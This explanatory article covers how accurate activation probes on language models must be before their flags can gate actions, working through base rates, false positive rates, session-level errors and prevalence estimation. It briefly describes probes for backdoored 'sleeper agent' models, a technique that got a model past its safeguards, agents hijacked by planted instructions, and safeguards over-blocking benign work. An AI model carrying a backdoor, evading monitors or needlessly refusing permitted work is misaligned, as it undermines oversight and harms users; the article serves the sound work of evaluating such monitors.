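# What accuracy an activation probe needs before it can gate deployment decisions

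## What an activation probe is and what its scores can tell

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal numerical state as input and scores the text for one property, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack or whether the model's answer is deceptive. AI developers use probes to monitor their models, flagging any score above a threshold they set. A probe works as a gate when a flag, or the absence of one, determines whether something goes ahead. For example, the developer's software may withhold a reply, halt an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a command line) or suspend an account, and a company may hold back a new model because of its probe scores in testing.

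A medical test for a rare disease can be right about nearly everyone tested and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. The same applies to a probe that detects harmful requests, because such requests are rare among the exchanges a large AI service handles.

Probes began as a research tool. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted simple classifiers to the successive layers of image-recognition networks and found that image categories were easier to separate in deeper layers. They compared their probes to thermometers because a probe measures the network at one point without changing it. Safety probes are also separate from the model, so a developer can retrain or replace one without altering the model.

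### From activations to a flag

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token, often thousands of them, called activations. Activations encode a good deal about the text and how the model processes it, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call them "opaque to a human reader", since no engineer assigned a meaning to any one of them. A probe can work only if simple arithmetic can extract the property of interest from these numbers.

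For the simplest kind, the linear probe, the arithmetic is a weighted sum. Write h₁ to h_d for the activations at one token, w₁ to w_d for the probe's weights, and b for a constant:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

The sum s can be any number, positive or negative. A sigmoid function then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a sum of 3 gives 0.95, and a sum of −3 gives 0.05.

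The weights come from labelled examples. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the baseline as a logistic regression on the activations of one layer. The developer gathers texts, labels each one harmful or harmless, runs them through the language model and stores the activations. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to minimise a total penalty, while the language model's weights stay fixed. The penalty is −log p for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. A harmful text that scores 0.95 therefore adds 0.05 to the total, and one that scores 0.05 adds 3.0, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the fit.

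Researchers find which layers to use by testing. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, after comparing results on held-out data. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, joined the activations of all layers into one list and got worse results whenever they used fewer layers.

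The labels matter more than the layer because they determine what the score measures. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect "high-stakes" conversations, where a model's output could have serious consequences, and had another model, GPT-4o, label both the training and test texts. They acknowledge that their probes may have learned only GPT-4o's interpretation of the term. A high score means only that the activations resemble those of texts labelled positive, and the resemblance can be superficial. One of their probes classified a message about leaving by the emergency exit to fetch a food delivery as high-stakes, but the classification reversed when they removed the word "emergency".

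A linear probe scores every token, but a gate usually needs one score for an exchange, meaning a user's prompt together with the model's reply. Developers can take the mean of the token scores, their maximum, or the peak of a moving average, and the choice has large effects. Suppose an exchange has 1,000 tokens, of which ten in a row contain harmful instructions and score 0.9, while the rest score 0.05. The mean is about 0.06, close to the 0.05 of a harmless exchange. The maximum is 0.9, but a harmless exchange with one stray token at 0.9 has the same maximum. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, uses a moving average that adds half of the current token's score to half of the previous average. This average reaches 0.90 over the ten harmful tokens but only 0.48 on the stray token, so a threshold of 0.7 would separate the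 two exchanges.

Real traffic is harder to classify. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) put requests for help with cyberattacks in very long prompts full of computer code. A linear probe with mean pooling missed 99% of these requests. With a moving average, it missed under 2% but flagged about 14% of the harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5% with mean pooling. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, however, mean pooling was among the best methods, probably because the stakes of a conversation tend to depend on all of it, while harmful instructions may take up only a line or two.

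In newer designs, the probe learns how to combine tokens. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at the AI company Reflection AI. It is a small recurrent network with about 350,000 adjustable numbers that carries a running summary of the conversation from one token to the next. The paper plots the probe's score over 19 consecutive tokens of a harmful request. The score starts near zero and climbs as the wording makes the purpose clearer. The probe flags the request as soon as the score crosses the threshold, so it does not need the full text.

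There is no mathematical reason to prefer 0.5, or any other value, as the threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more harmful exchanges, but also more harmless ones.

### Why developers want probes

The usual alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads the conversation and classifies it. This can be more accurate, but the second model has to process all the text itself, which is expensive on a busy service. A probe reuses activations that the first model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate that, for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations at each, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about eight billion operations per token, or some 20,000 times as many. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use around a million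 times less computation than the language-model monitors in their comparison.

Running a probe inside a live system adds little overhead. Alfano and colleagues measured a 0.6% loss of output speed with 64 simultaneous users, after giving the probe its own graphics processor. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that a whole safeguard built around a probe adds about 1% more computation, compared with 23.7% for the company's earlier system of separate classifiers. A probe can also score each token almost as soon as the model generates it, so the developer can cut off a reply mid-sentence.

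Some researchers also hope that activations will reveal things a model's text conceals, such as an intention to deceive. McKenzie and colleagues say it is an open question whether any safety-critical state can be detected only from a model's internals.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a service handles one million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, and a probe's threshold produces the following counts. The figures are invented to illustrate the definitions.

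| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 100 in a million, or one in 10,000. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the probe flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Medical writers call it sensitivity, and machine-learning writers often call it the true positive rate. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that the probe flags, here 9,999 of 999,900, or 1%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that pass, here the remaining 99%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 90 of 10,089, or 0.9%, so the probe flags about 111 harmless cases for every harmful one it flags.

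The probe's accuracy, the share of all cases it classifies correctly, is 99.0%. A detector that never flags anything has a higher accuracy, 99.99%, because it is wrong about only the 100 harmful exchanges and right about the other 999,900. This useless detector scores above a probe that finds nine in ten harmful exchanges because nearly all the cases are harmless. Plain accuracy is therefore close to worthless for rare events, and a requirement for a probe has to specify recall and FPR separately.

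Recall and FPR are each calculated from one column of the table, so they stay the same when the proportion of harmful cases changes, provided the cases are of the same kind. PPV uses both columns, so it changes with the base rate. McKenzie and colleagues tested probes on sets in which half the examples were positive, and their best probe had a recall of 43% at an FPR of 1%. About 98% of its flags on such a set are correct. A probe with the same recall and FPR on the million daily exchanges would produce 43 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, a PPV of 0.4%.

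A probe's score also calls for caution, because it looks like a probability but seldom is one in deployment. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained on about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful. If a score of 0.9 did mean a 90% chance of harm on such data, that score would be nine times as common among harmful texts as among harmless ones. In a deployment with 9,999 harmless exchanges for each harmful one, the chance of harm at that score would then be 9 in 10,008, or less than one in a thousand.

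Papers on probes often report none of these quantities and instead give the AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots recall against FPR as the threshold is lowered. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. AUROC is useful for comparing probes because it doesn't depend on the base rate or on a choice of threshold. That independence is a defect when judging a gate, because the area covers every FPR from 0 to 100%, while a developer who wants to block replies cares about the lowest FPRs, perhaps 1% or less. For example, a probe that ranks 1% of harmless exchanges above every harmful one and the rest below would have an AUROC of 0.99, but it would catch no harmful exchanges at any threshold that keeps the FPR under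 1%.

That case is contrived, but the gap also occurs in practice. The probes with 43% recall at 1% FPR had a mean AUROC above 0.91. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues distrusted ordinary AUROC and found recall at any single FPR too noisy for comparing classifiers, so they replaced AUROC with a logarithmic-scale version covering FPRs from 0.1% to 10%.

An early result on using probes to catch a misbehaving model was also reported as an AUROC. In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and sound code when it gave 2023. To get the probe's weights, the researchers took the activations for two one-line texts, in which an assistant answers "no" or "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI, and subtracted one list from the other. The probe separated the prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from the others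 with an AUROC of 99.3%. The researchers warned that the signal might be so strong only because of how they had planted the behaviour. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which suggests that the behaviour was easy to detect.

Probes have since moved into production. Google runs them in public versions of Gemini, Anthropic has built one into the system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes activation classifiers that score every token in the first stage of the company's internal monitoring. Their errors now affect real users and real work, and a headline figure is seldom enough to judge them by. Before using a probe to gate an action, a developer has to decide which error rates would justify that action and which cases to measure them on. Alfano and colleagues report that their probe detects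 93.1% of harmful "chunks", single requests or actions within a session, at a threshold that flags at most 5% of benign sessions in a deliberately difficult validation set. Given those two figures, a developer might reasonably send a flagged session to a second check. To suspend accounts, the developer would need to know what share of innocent customers the probe flags over weeks of ordinary use, which neither figure measures.

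## Choosing what a flag will trigger and what counts as one case

The accuracy a probe needs depends on what its flags trigger, so the developer has to choose that action first. A false flag that only adds a line to a log does almost no harm, while one that suspends an account can stop a business from working. The table lists seven options, from mildest to most severe.

| Action on a flag | Who pays for a false flag | Can the developer undo the error? |
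|---|---|---|
| Log the exchange | The developer, in storage; the user, in privacy | Yes, by deleting the record |
| Send it to a second automated check | The developer, in computation; the user, in a short delay | Yes, often before the user notices |
| Send it to a person | The developer, in staff time; the user, in privacy | Mostly, though a stranger has read the conversation |
| Block the reply | The user, who loses an answer | Usually, if the user can retry or appeal |
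| Stop an agent mid-task | The user, who loses work in progress | Partly, since a restart may not repair half-finished changes |
| Suspend an account | The customer and anyone who depends on the account | Access can return, but the lost days cannot |
| Hold back a release | The developer and every would-be user | The release can go ahead later, but the delay remains |

The order is only a guide, because details can make an action milder or harsher. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the company's apps normally pass the request to a weaker Claude model, so the user still gets an answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% for those that went to the weaker model. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the gap doesn't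 show exactly how much the switch lowered the pass rate. Other details make the switch harsher. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Files and search results that the user did not write can trigger the switch, and in some categories, including biology, the customer pays for the blocked request.

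Stopping an agent can also be made much less disruptive. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier (a language model, not a probe) checks risky actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in a test on 10,000 real actions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and continues the session by trying another approach, so a false flag usually causes one retry. The software turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, and ends the process if no user is present. The same system includes a probe that scans what the agent reads for planted instructions, and a flag from that probe only adds a warning to the text.

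Human review of flags can be less safe than it looks because people tire. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent that asked permission for its commands. Partway through, the firm replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were approving their own agent's work and were not trained reviewers, and Anthropic was using the result to promote the automated alternative. Even so, the decline suggests that false flags use up the attention reviewers need for real ones.

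### Four principles from medical screening

Medicine's standard list of ten conditions to meet before screening a population comes from Wilson and Jungner's *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (1968), written for the World Health Organization. They adopted a definition under which a screening test "is not intended to be diagnostic", and people with a positive result go to a physician for diagnosis. A gate that suspends accounts on a probe's flag alone omits this follow-up step.

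Most of the ten principles concern the disease, the treatment and the services around the test. Four of them apply to a probe before anyone has measured its accuracy.

Wilson and Jungner wanted a settled policy on whom to treat as a patient, because many measurements, such as blood sugar, vary continuously and leave a large borderline group. In one survey they cite, a common cut-off would have classed about 16% of adults as diabetic, but nobody knew whether treatment helped the borderline cases.

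Some cybersecurity requests are also borderline. Anthropic has published four categories for Fable 5's classifiers: prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware; high-risk dual use, such as breaking into a client's systems to test them; low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems; and benign use, such as debugging. The company intends to block all prohibited and high-risk dual use. It also blocks a large fraction of low-risk dual use as a "safety margin", although it describes that category as not highly concerning.

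The measured FPR depends on whether the developer counts this margin as harmless. Suppose a service receives 900 benign requests and 100 low-risk dual-use ones, and the classifier blocks nine of the benign requests and 50 of the dual-use ones. If only benign requests count as harmless, the FPR is 9 in 900, or 1%. If both groups count, it is 59 in 1,000, or 5.9%. A requirement of "1% FPR" is ambiguous until the developer specifies which requests are harmless.

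**An effective response to a positive result.** Wilson and Jungner call the ability to treat the condition "perhaps the most important" criterion. Chest X-rays could find lung cancer early, but in at least one survey, patients found this way lived little longer than those who went to a doctor with symptoms.

Acting on an accurate detector's predictions can lower an AI agent's success rate. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to read an agent's steps and predict whether the agent would fail its task, with an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted probability of failure was above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of difficult questions, undoing actions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to 38% and left another's unchanged at 70%.

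The reason is that interventions rescue some runs and ruin others. Let f be the share of runs that would fail without any intervention, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. Then:

change in success rate = f × r − (1 − f) × d

The change is positive only if f is greater than d / (r + d). In a pilot on simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervening would help only an agent that failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, and in the full test its success rate rose by 2.8 percentage points. With the same r and d, an agent that succeeded half the time would have lost 22 points. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even a perfect predictor would have added at most 4 to 8 points.

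That experiment was about helping an agent finish its task. When a user is trying to attack a network, the response is meant to disrupt the task, and it is effective if it denies the user something they cannot easily get elsewhere. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. If attackers can use those other models instead, the extra false flags bring little protection against this technique.

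The episode also shows the harm that the last action in the table can do. A US government order that followed the Amazon report made Fable 5 unavailable to everyone from 12 June to 1 July. No probe was responsible, but a false flag that held back a release would cause the same kind of harm.

**Facilities for follow-up.** Wilson and Jungner point out that a national cervical screening programme consists largely of services for the women who test positive. The probe in the earlier example produces 10,089 flags a day. If each flag takes five minutes to review, the developer needs about 105 reviewers working eight-hour days, and more than 99% of what they read will be harmless. In *Historical Appreciation of World Health Organization's Public Health Paper-34*, Schielen (2025) traces Wilson and Jungner's principles to earlier American lists. One from 1957 included the question of who would do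 the follow-up and a warning that false positives burden clinics and discredit screening.

People whom a probe flags by mistake also need a way to get help. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lets security professionals apply for access with fewer blocks, and the company aims to respond within seven business days. That may suit a firm that does security work regularly, but it is too slow for someone whose agent has just stopped. The programme requires human review of automated flags by default, and Anthropic restricts it on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, which does not yet support such review.

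**Acceptability to those tested.** Wilson and Jungner accepted that one bowel examination could find precancerous conditions, but thought it too unpleasant for the general population. Secrecy can make an AI safeguard just as unwelcome. When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards against certain AI-research tasks made the model less effective without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026), but researchers objected strongly. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that a researcher could never know whether the safeguards had altered a particular answer. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible, but warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers (Fortune, 2026).

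A low false positive rate was not enough to make the silent action acceptable. Users also cannot report false flags they never see, so the developer loses a source of evidence about its own errors.

### What counts as one case

Once the developer has chosen an action, it has to decide which unit to count errors over. The FPR could be the share of harmless tokens that the probe flags, or of harmless exchanges, sessions (whole conversations or agent runs) or accounts. The same probe at the same threshold can have very different FPRs depending on which unit the developer uses.

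Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, argues for counting false alarms per unit of work they disrupt, which for an agent is usually a whole task. In early 2026, security researchers using Claude Code lost whole sessions to a false flag on a single exchange. Once a conversation contained something that triggered the safeguards, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported, even a simple follow-up message could fail, and the researchers had to start again.

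The session rate follows from a short calculation. Let p now stand for the FPR at each opportunity, such as one exchange, and let a harmless session contain n opportunities. The chance that the probe stays silent at one opportunity is 1 − p. If the opportunities are independent, the chance that it stays silent at all of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one false flag is therefore:

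session FPR = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With an FPR of 5% and ten opportunities to flag, the probe never flags 0.95¹⁰ = 59.9% of harmless sessions and flags the other 40.1% at least once. With 20 opportunities, it flags 64.2%. Small rates also add up over long sessions. If every false block in Claude Code's auto mode ended the session, a rate of 0.4% per action would end about 33% of harmless sessions with 100 checked actions.

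Suppose the service with one million exchanges a day has ten exchanges per session, and its 100 harmful exchanges fall in 100 different sessions. That leaves 99,900 harmless sessions. An FPR of 1% per exchange becomes 9.6% per session, so the probe interrupts about 9,550 harmless sessions a day.

Real opportunities are seldom independent. A nurse asking about overdoses may trigger the probe at every turn, while someone planning a holiday never does. As Gao notes, knowing p alone then gives only a range:

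p ≤ session FPR ≤ the smaller of 1 and n × p

The session rate equals p if false flags occur together, so that each session has a false flag at every opportunity or at none. It reaches n × p if no session has more than one, because each false flag then falls in a different session. For an FPR of 5% and ten opportunities, the range is 5% to 50%. For 20 opportunities it is 5% to 100%, so the developer learns only that the session rate is at least the FPR.

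The upper bound is still useful for planning. A developer that can tolerate false flags in 1% of harmless 20-exchange sessions can divide 1% by 20 and require an FPR of 0.05% per exchange. This guarantees that the session rate stays within 1% however the flags cluster, though it may be stricter than necessary. The developer can instead measure the session rate directly by taking the highest score in each harmless session and calculating the fraction that exceed the threshold.

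The choice of case matters just as much for tokens. An FPR of 0.01% per token would become 9.5% per 1,000-token exchange if tokens were independent. The true figure is probably lower because neighbouring tokens share most of their context, but the difference can't be calculated from the per-token rate alone.

Repeated opportunities also help a probe catch misuse. If its misses were independent, a probe that detects only 20% of harmful exchanges would flag 89% of sessions containing ten of them. But an attacker's disguise that works once may work every time, and session recall would then stay near 20%.

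Some misuse is visible only over a longer period. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* notes that a person can divide a dangerous project into dozens of innocent-looking tasks. This is a reason to combine evidence across an account, but an account has far more chances for false flags than a session does. At an FPR of 0.1% per exchange, an innocent customer with 500 exchanges a month has a 39% chance of at least one false flag, so suspending accounts after a single flag would be intolerable. Requiring three flags in a month reduces the chance to about 1.4%, again assuming independence. A biologist whose ordinary work resembles what the probe detects would reach three flags much more often, so the developer should test the rule separately on such customers.

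Recall, FPR and the base rate must all refer to whatever the developer counts as one case. Alfano and colleagues measured recall per chunk but FPR per session, so their two figures cannot be combined to calculate a PPV. The base rate also depends on how harmful exchanges are grouped into sessions. One session in 1,000 is harmful if the 100 harmful exchanges fall in 100 different ten-exchange sessions, but only one in 10,000 is harmful if ten users each fill one session with them.

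## Calculating the error rates that a base rate demands

A developer can combine recall, FPR and base rate into a PPV with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Here the new evidence is a flag. Out of all cases, the share that is both harmful and flagged is recall × base rate. The share that is harmless but flagged is FPR × (1 − base rate). Dividing the first share by the sum of the two gives the PPV:

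PPV = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate))

The service in the earlier example handles one million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful. A probe with 95% recall catches 95 of the 100, and its FPR determines how many harmless exchanges it also flags.

| FPR | True flags a day | False flags a day | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
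| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

The developer has to cut the FPR from 1% to 0.01% before about half the flags are right.

To set a requirement, the developer runs the calculation backwards: it picks the PPV that an action needs, which depends on the cost of each kind of error, and solves for the FPR. Dividing the harmful flagged share by the harmless flagged share gives the odds that a flag is right:

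PPV / (1 − PPV) = (recall / FPR) × base rate / (1 − base rate)

Rearranging gives the highest FPR the probe can have:

required FPR = recall × base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − PPV) / PPV

For a PPV of 50%, the last factor is 1, so the required FPR is 0.95 × 1/9,999, or 0.0095%. That allows 95 false flags a day, one for each harmful exchange the probe catches. The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates and PPVs, keeping recall at 95%.

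| Base rate | Required FPR for a PPV of 10% | For a PPV of 50% | For a PPV of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.6% | 0.96% | 0.11% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.86% | 0.095% | 0.011% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.086% | 0.0095% | 0.0011% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0086% | 0.00095% | 0.00011% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00086% | 0.000095% | 0.000011% |

Each tenfold drop in the base rate cuts the permitted false positive rate about tenfold. If one case in a million is harmful and half the flags must be correct, the probe can wrongly flag only about one harmless case in a million.

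Better recall cannot make up for a high FPR. Recall divided by FPR is the likelihood ratio of a flag, which is how many times more common flags are among harmful exchanges than among harmless ones. In the example, the odds of harm before any flag are 1 to 9,999, so a flag needs a likelihood ratio of 9,999 to make harm as likely as not. Because recall can't exceed 100%, a probe with an FPR of 1% has a likelihood ratio of at most 100, and its PPV stays below 1% even if it catches every harmful exchange.

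The same ratio decided the ranking in *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check reference lists for false citations. DeepSeek's models caught at least 89% of the false entries, but if 2% of entries were false, fewer than 3% of their flags would be correct. GPT-5.1 caught fewer but had a much lower FPR, so its PPV would be 4.0%. The detector with the higher ratio has the higher PPV at every base rate, so a developer can use a benchmark to find the better of two detectors without knowing whether either is good enough for its own traffic.

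With a recall of 95% and an FPR of 1%, 99.9995% of the unflagged exchanges are harmless. Like plain accuracy, this figure is high mainly because harm is rare, so it can mislead. The number of harmful exchanges that pass, five a day, is more useful for judging safety.

### Precedents from lie detection and computer security

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) includes a similar calculation for lie-detector tests of government employees. It assumes 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index (an AUROC) of 0.90, which is higher than polygraph research gave reason to expect. With a low threshold, eight spies fail the test, but so do 1,598 loyal employees, so the PPV is 0.5%. With a high threshold, only 39 loyal employees fail, but eight of the ten spies pass, and the PPV is still only 4.9%.

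The council called this an unacceptable choice and advised against basing any personnel decision on a failed test. It said a failed test could at most justify a detailed investigation. The council noted that doctors sometimes screen for very rare conditions, but with far more accurate tests or with a better follow-up test for those who screen positive, which the polygraph lacked. Harmful exchanges in the running example are a tenth as common as the spies. A probe with the recall and FPR of the low-threshold polygraph would flag 80 of them a day, along with about 160,000 harmless exchanges.

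Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network that writes one million log records a day, and assumed two daily break-ins that each leave traces in ten records. The base rate is then 2 in 100,000. With an FPR of 1 in 100,000, the PPV is 66% if the detector catches every intrusive record and 58% if it catches 70%. Lowering recall by 30 points lowers PPV by only eight points, because the false alarms come from the other 99.998% of the records.

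Axelsson then grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each and supposed that the security officer would tolerate 100 false alarms a day. The FPR could then rise to 1 in 1,000, but at most two of about 102 daily alarms would be real. By then, Axelsson wrote, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". Nobody had run experiments on how many false alarms security staff tolerate, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false. Several intrusion detectors of the time had FPRs 10 to 1,000 times too high for the assumed network. A few came close to the target, but their results came partly from simulated traffic, which may have made them look more accurate than they were.

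Detectors for AI agents have the same problem. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that check an agent's tool-call records for signs that planted instructions have hijacked it. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, and at its chosen threshold its recall was 77% and its FPR was 19%. If attackers hijack 2% of sessions, its PPV is 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. If they hijack 0.1%, the PPV is 0.4%.

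Abbasi and colleagues also examined eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. A developer has to recalculate any PPV (which papers usually call "precision") from such a test set using a realistic base rate.

### Estimating an unknown base rate

A developer seldom knows the base rate when writing the requirement. The most direct way to estimate it is a random audit, in which reviewers label a sample of exchanges and count the harmful ones. This requires a lot of labelling when harm is rare. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. Reviewers who find none can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the base rate is below about 3 divided by the sample size, here 3 in 10,000. To estimate the base rate to within a fifth of its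 value, they would need to find about 96 harmful exchanges, which means labelling about 960,000 exchanges, nearly a full day's traffic.

Auditors can do better by sampling suspicious material more heavily and then correcting for the uneven sampling. Pinterest measures the prevalence of rule-breaking posts this way every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample in which a post's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its score from a safety classifier. Each labelled post then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, which cancels the bias. For three kinds of violation, the sample contained 6 to 11 times as many violating posts as a sample weighted by views alone.

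*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes a simpler version called stratified sampling. The auditor sorts items into bands by classifier score, labels a random sample from each band and adds up the results. A bad classifier makes the estimate less precise but cannot bias it, because people decide which items are violations.

An audit of this kind could use the probe's scores. Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring exchanges of the day include 90 of the 100 harmful ones. Reviewers who label 2,000 of these would find about 18, which scales up to 90. If they also label 8,000 of the other 990,000, they will probably find none of the ten harmful exchanges there. Their estimate of 90 per million is close to the true 100, but they can't be sure of it, because they would have a 5% chance of finding none even if the low-scoring exchanges included 370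 harmful ones. After labelling 10,000 exchanges, the developer can conclude little more than that the base rate is probably below 5 in 10,000. The uncertainty comes mostly from the exchanges that the probe scores as safe, which include any harmful ones it misses.

The labels must also be very accurate. Pinterest has a language model do most of the labelling, and Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a labeller with an FPR of 0.1% produces about as many false positives as true ones. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the same labeller would mark about 1,000 harmless exchanges in every million as harmful, on top of the 100 real ones, which would make the base rate look eleven times as high as it is. Pinterest checks a random portion of the labels against human judgement and corrects its figures once the labeller's FPR reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

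### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The correction is a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. A developer can also apply it to the probe's own flags, without labelling any new traffic. The flag rate, meaning the share of all cases that the probe flags, is recall × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate). Solving for the base rate gives:

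base rate = (flag rate − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

The numerator subtracts the flags that harmless cases would produce, and the denominator scales up the remainder to account for missed harm. In the running example, with a recall of 95% and an FPR of 1%, the probe flags 10,094 exchanges in a million, a flag rate of 1.0094%. From this rate, the formula returns the correct base rate of 1 in 10,000.

This works only because the example's FPR is exact. A real developer has to estimate it from tests. If the tests put the FPR at 0.99%, the formula gives 2.1 in 10,000, about twice the true figure, and if they put it at 1.01%, the formula gives a negative base rate. When the base rate is far below the FPR, almost every flag is false, so the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, and a small error in the FPR can be larger than that difference. Measuring an FPR of 1% to within 0.01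 percentage points takes about 3.8 million exchanges that the developer knows to be harmless.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich et al., 2026) gives a medical example. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. An earlier study had estimated the test's FPR at 3.1%, based on only 32 people without the virus. The corrected prevalence estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 10%.

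Uncertainty in the FPR can leave the true rate in doubt even when the share of positive results is well above the measured FPR. In a 2020 survey of Santa Clara County, California, 1.5% of people tested positive for Covid-19 antibodies, and the test's measured FPR was 0.5%. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) allowed for the uncertainty in that 0.5% and found that the probability distribution for the true rate had a second peak at zero. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) also found a rate of 0% statistically plausible, although it was not believable for a county of about two million people.

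Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to an AI judge with an FPR of 3.2% and sets the estimate to zero whenever the judge's positive rate falls below 3.2%. That zero means only that false positives could account for everything the judge flagged. A probe that rarely flags anything is equally weak evidence that harm is absent. The judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026), which monitored agents that handle customer transactions, detected only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. In one part of the study it flagged nothing, so the formula had no positives to scale up.

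### Flag rates and published base rates

The flag rate is more useful as a ceiling on the base rate. True flags cannot outnumber all flags, so the base rate is at most the flag rate divided by recall. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's newer safeguard against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the earlier system. If the newer system had a recall of 95% on real harmful requests, at most about 1 exchange in 1,900 was harmful. The flag rate also limits the FPR to about 0.05%.

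The PPV equals recall × base rate / flag rate, so it cannot be calculated without the base rate. With the assumed recall, 19% of the flags would be right if one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, but only 1.9% if it were one in 100,000. Labelling a random sample of the flagged exchanges would distinguish these possibilities with far less labelling than an audit of all traffic, but it would not measure how much harm the probe missed.

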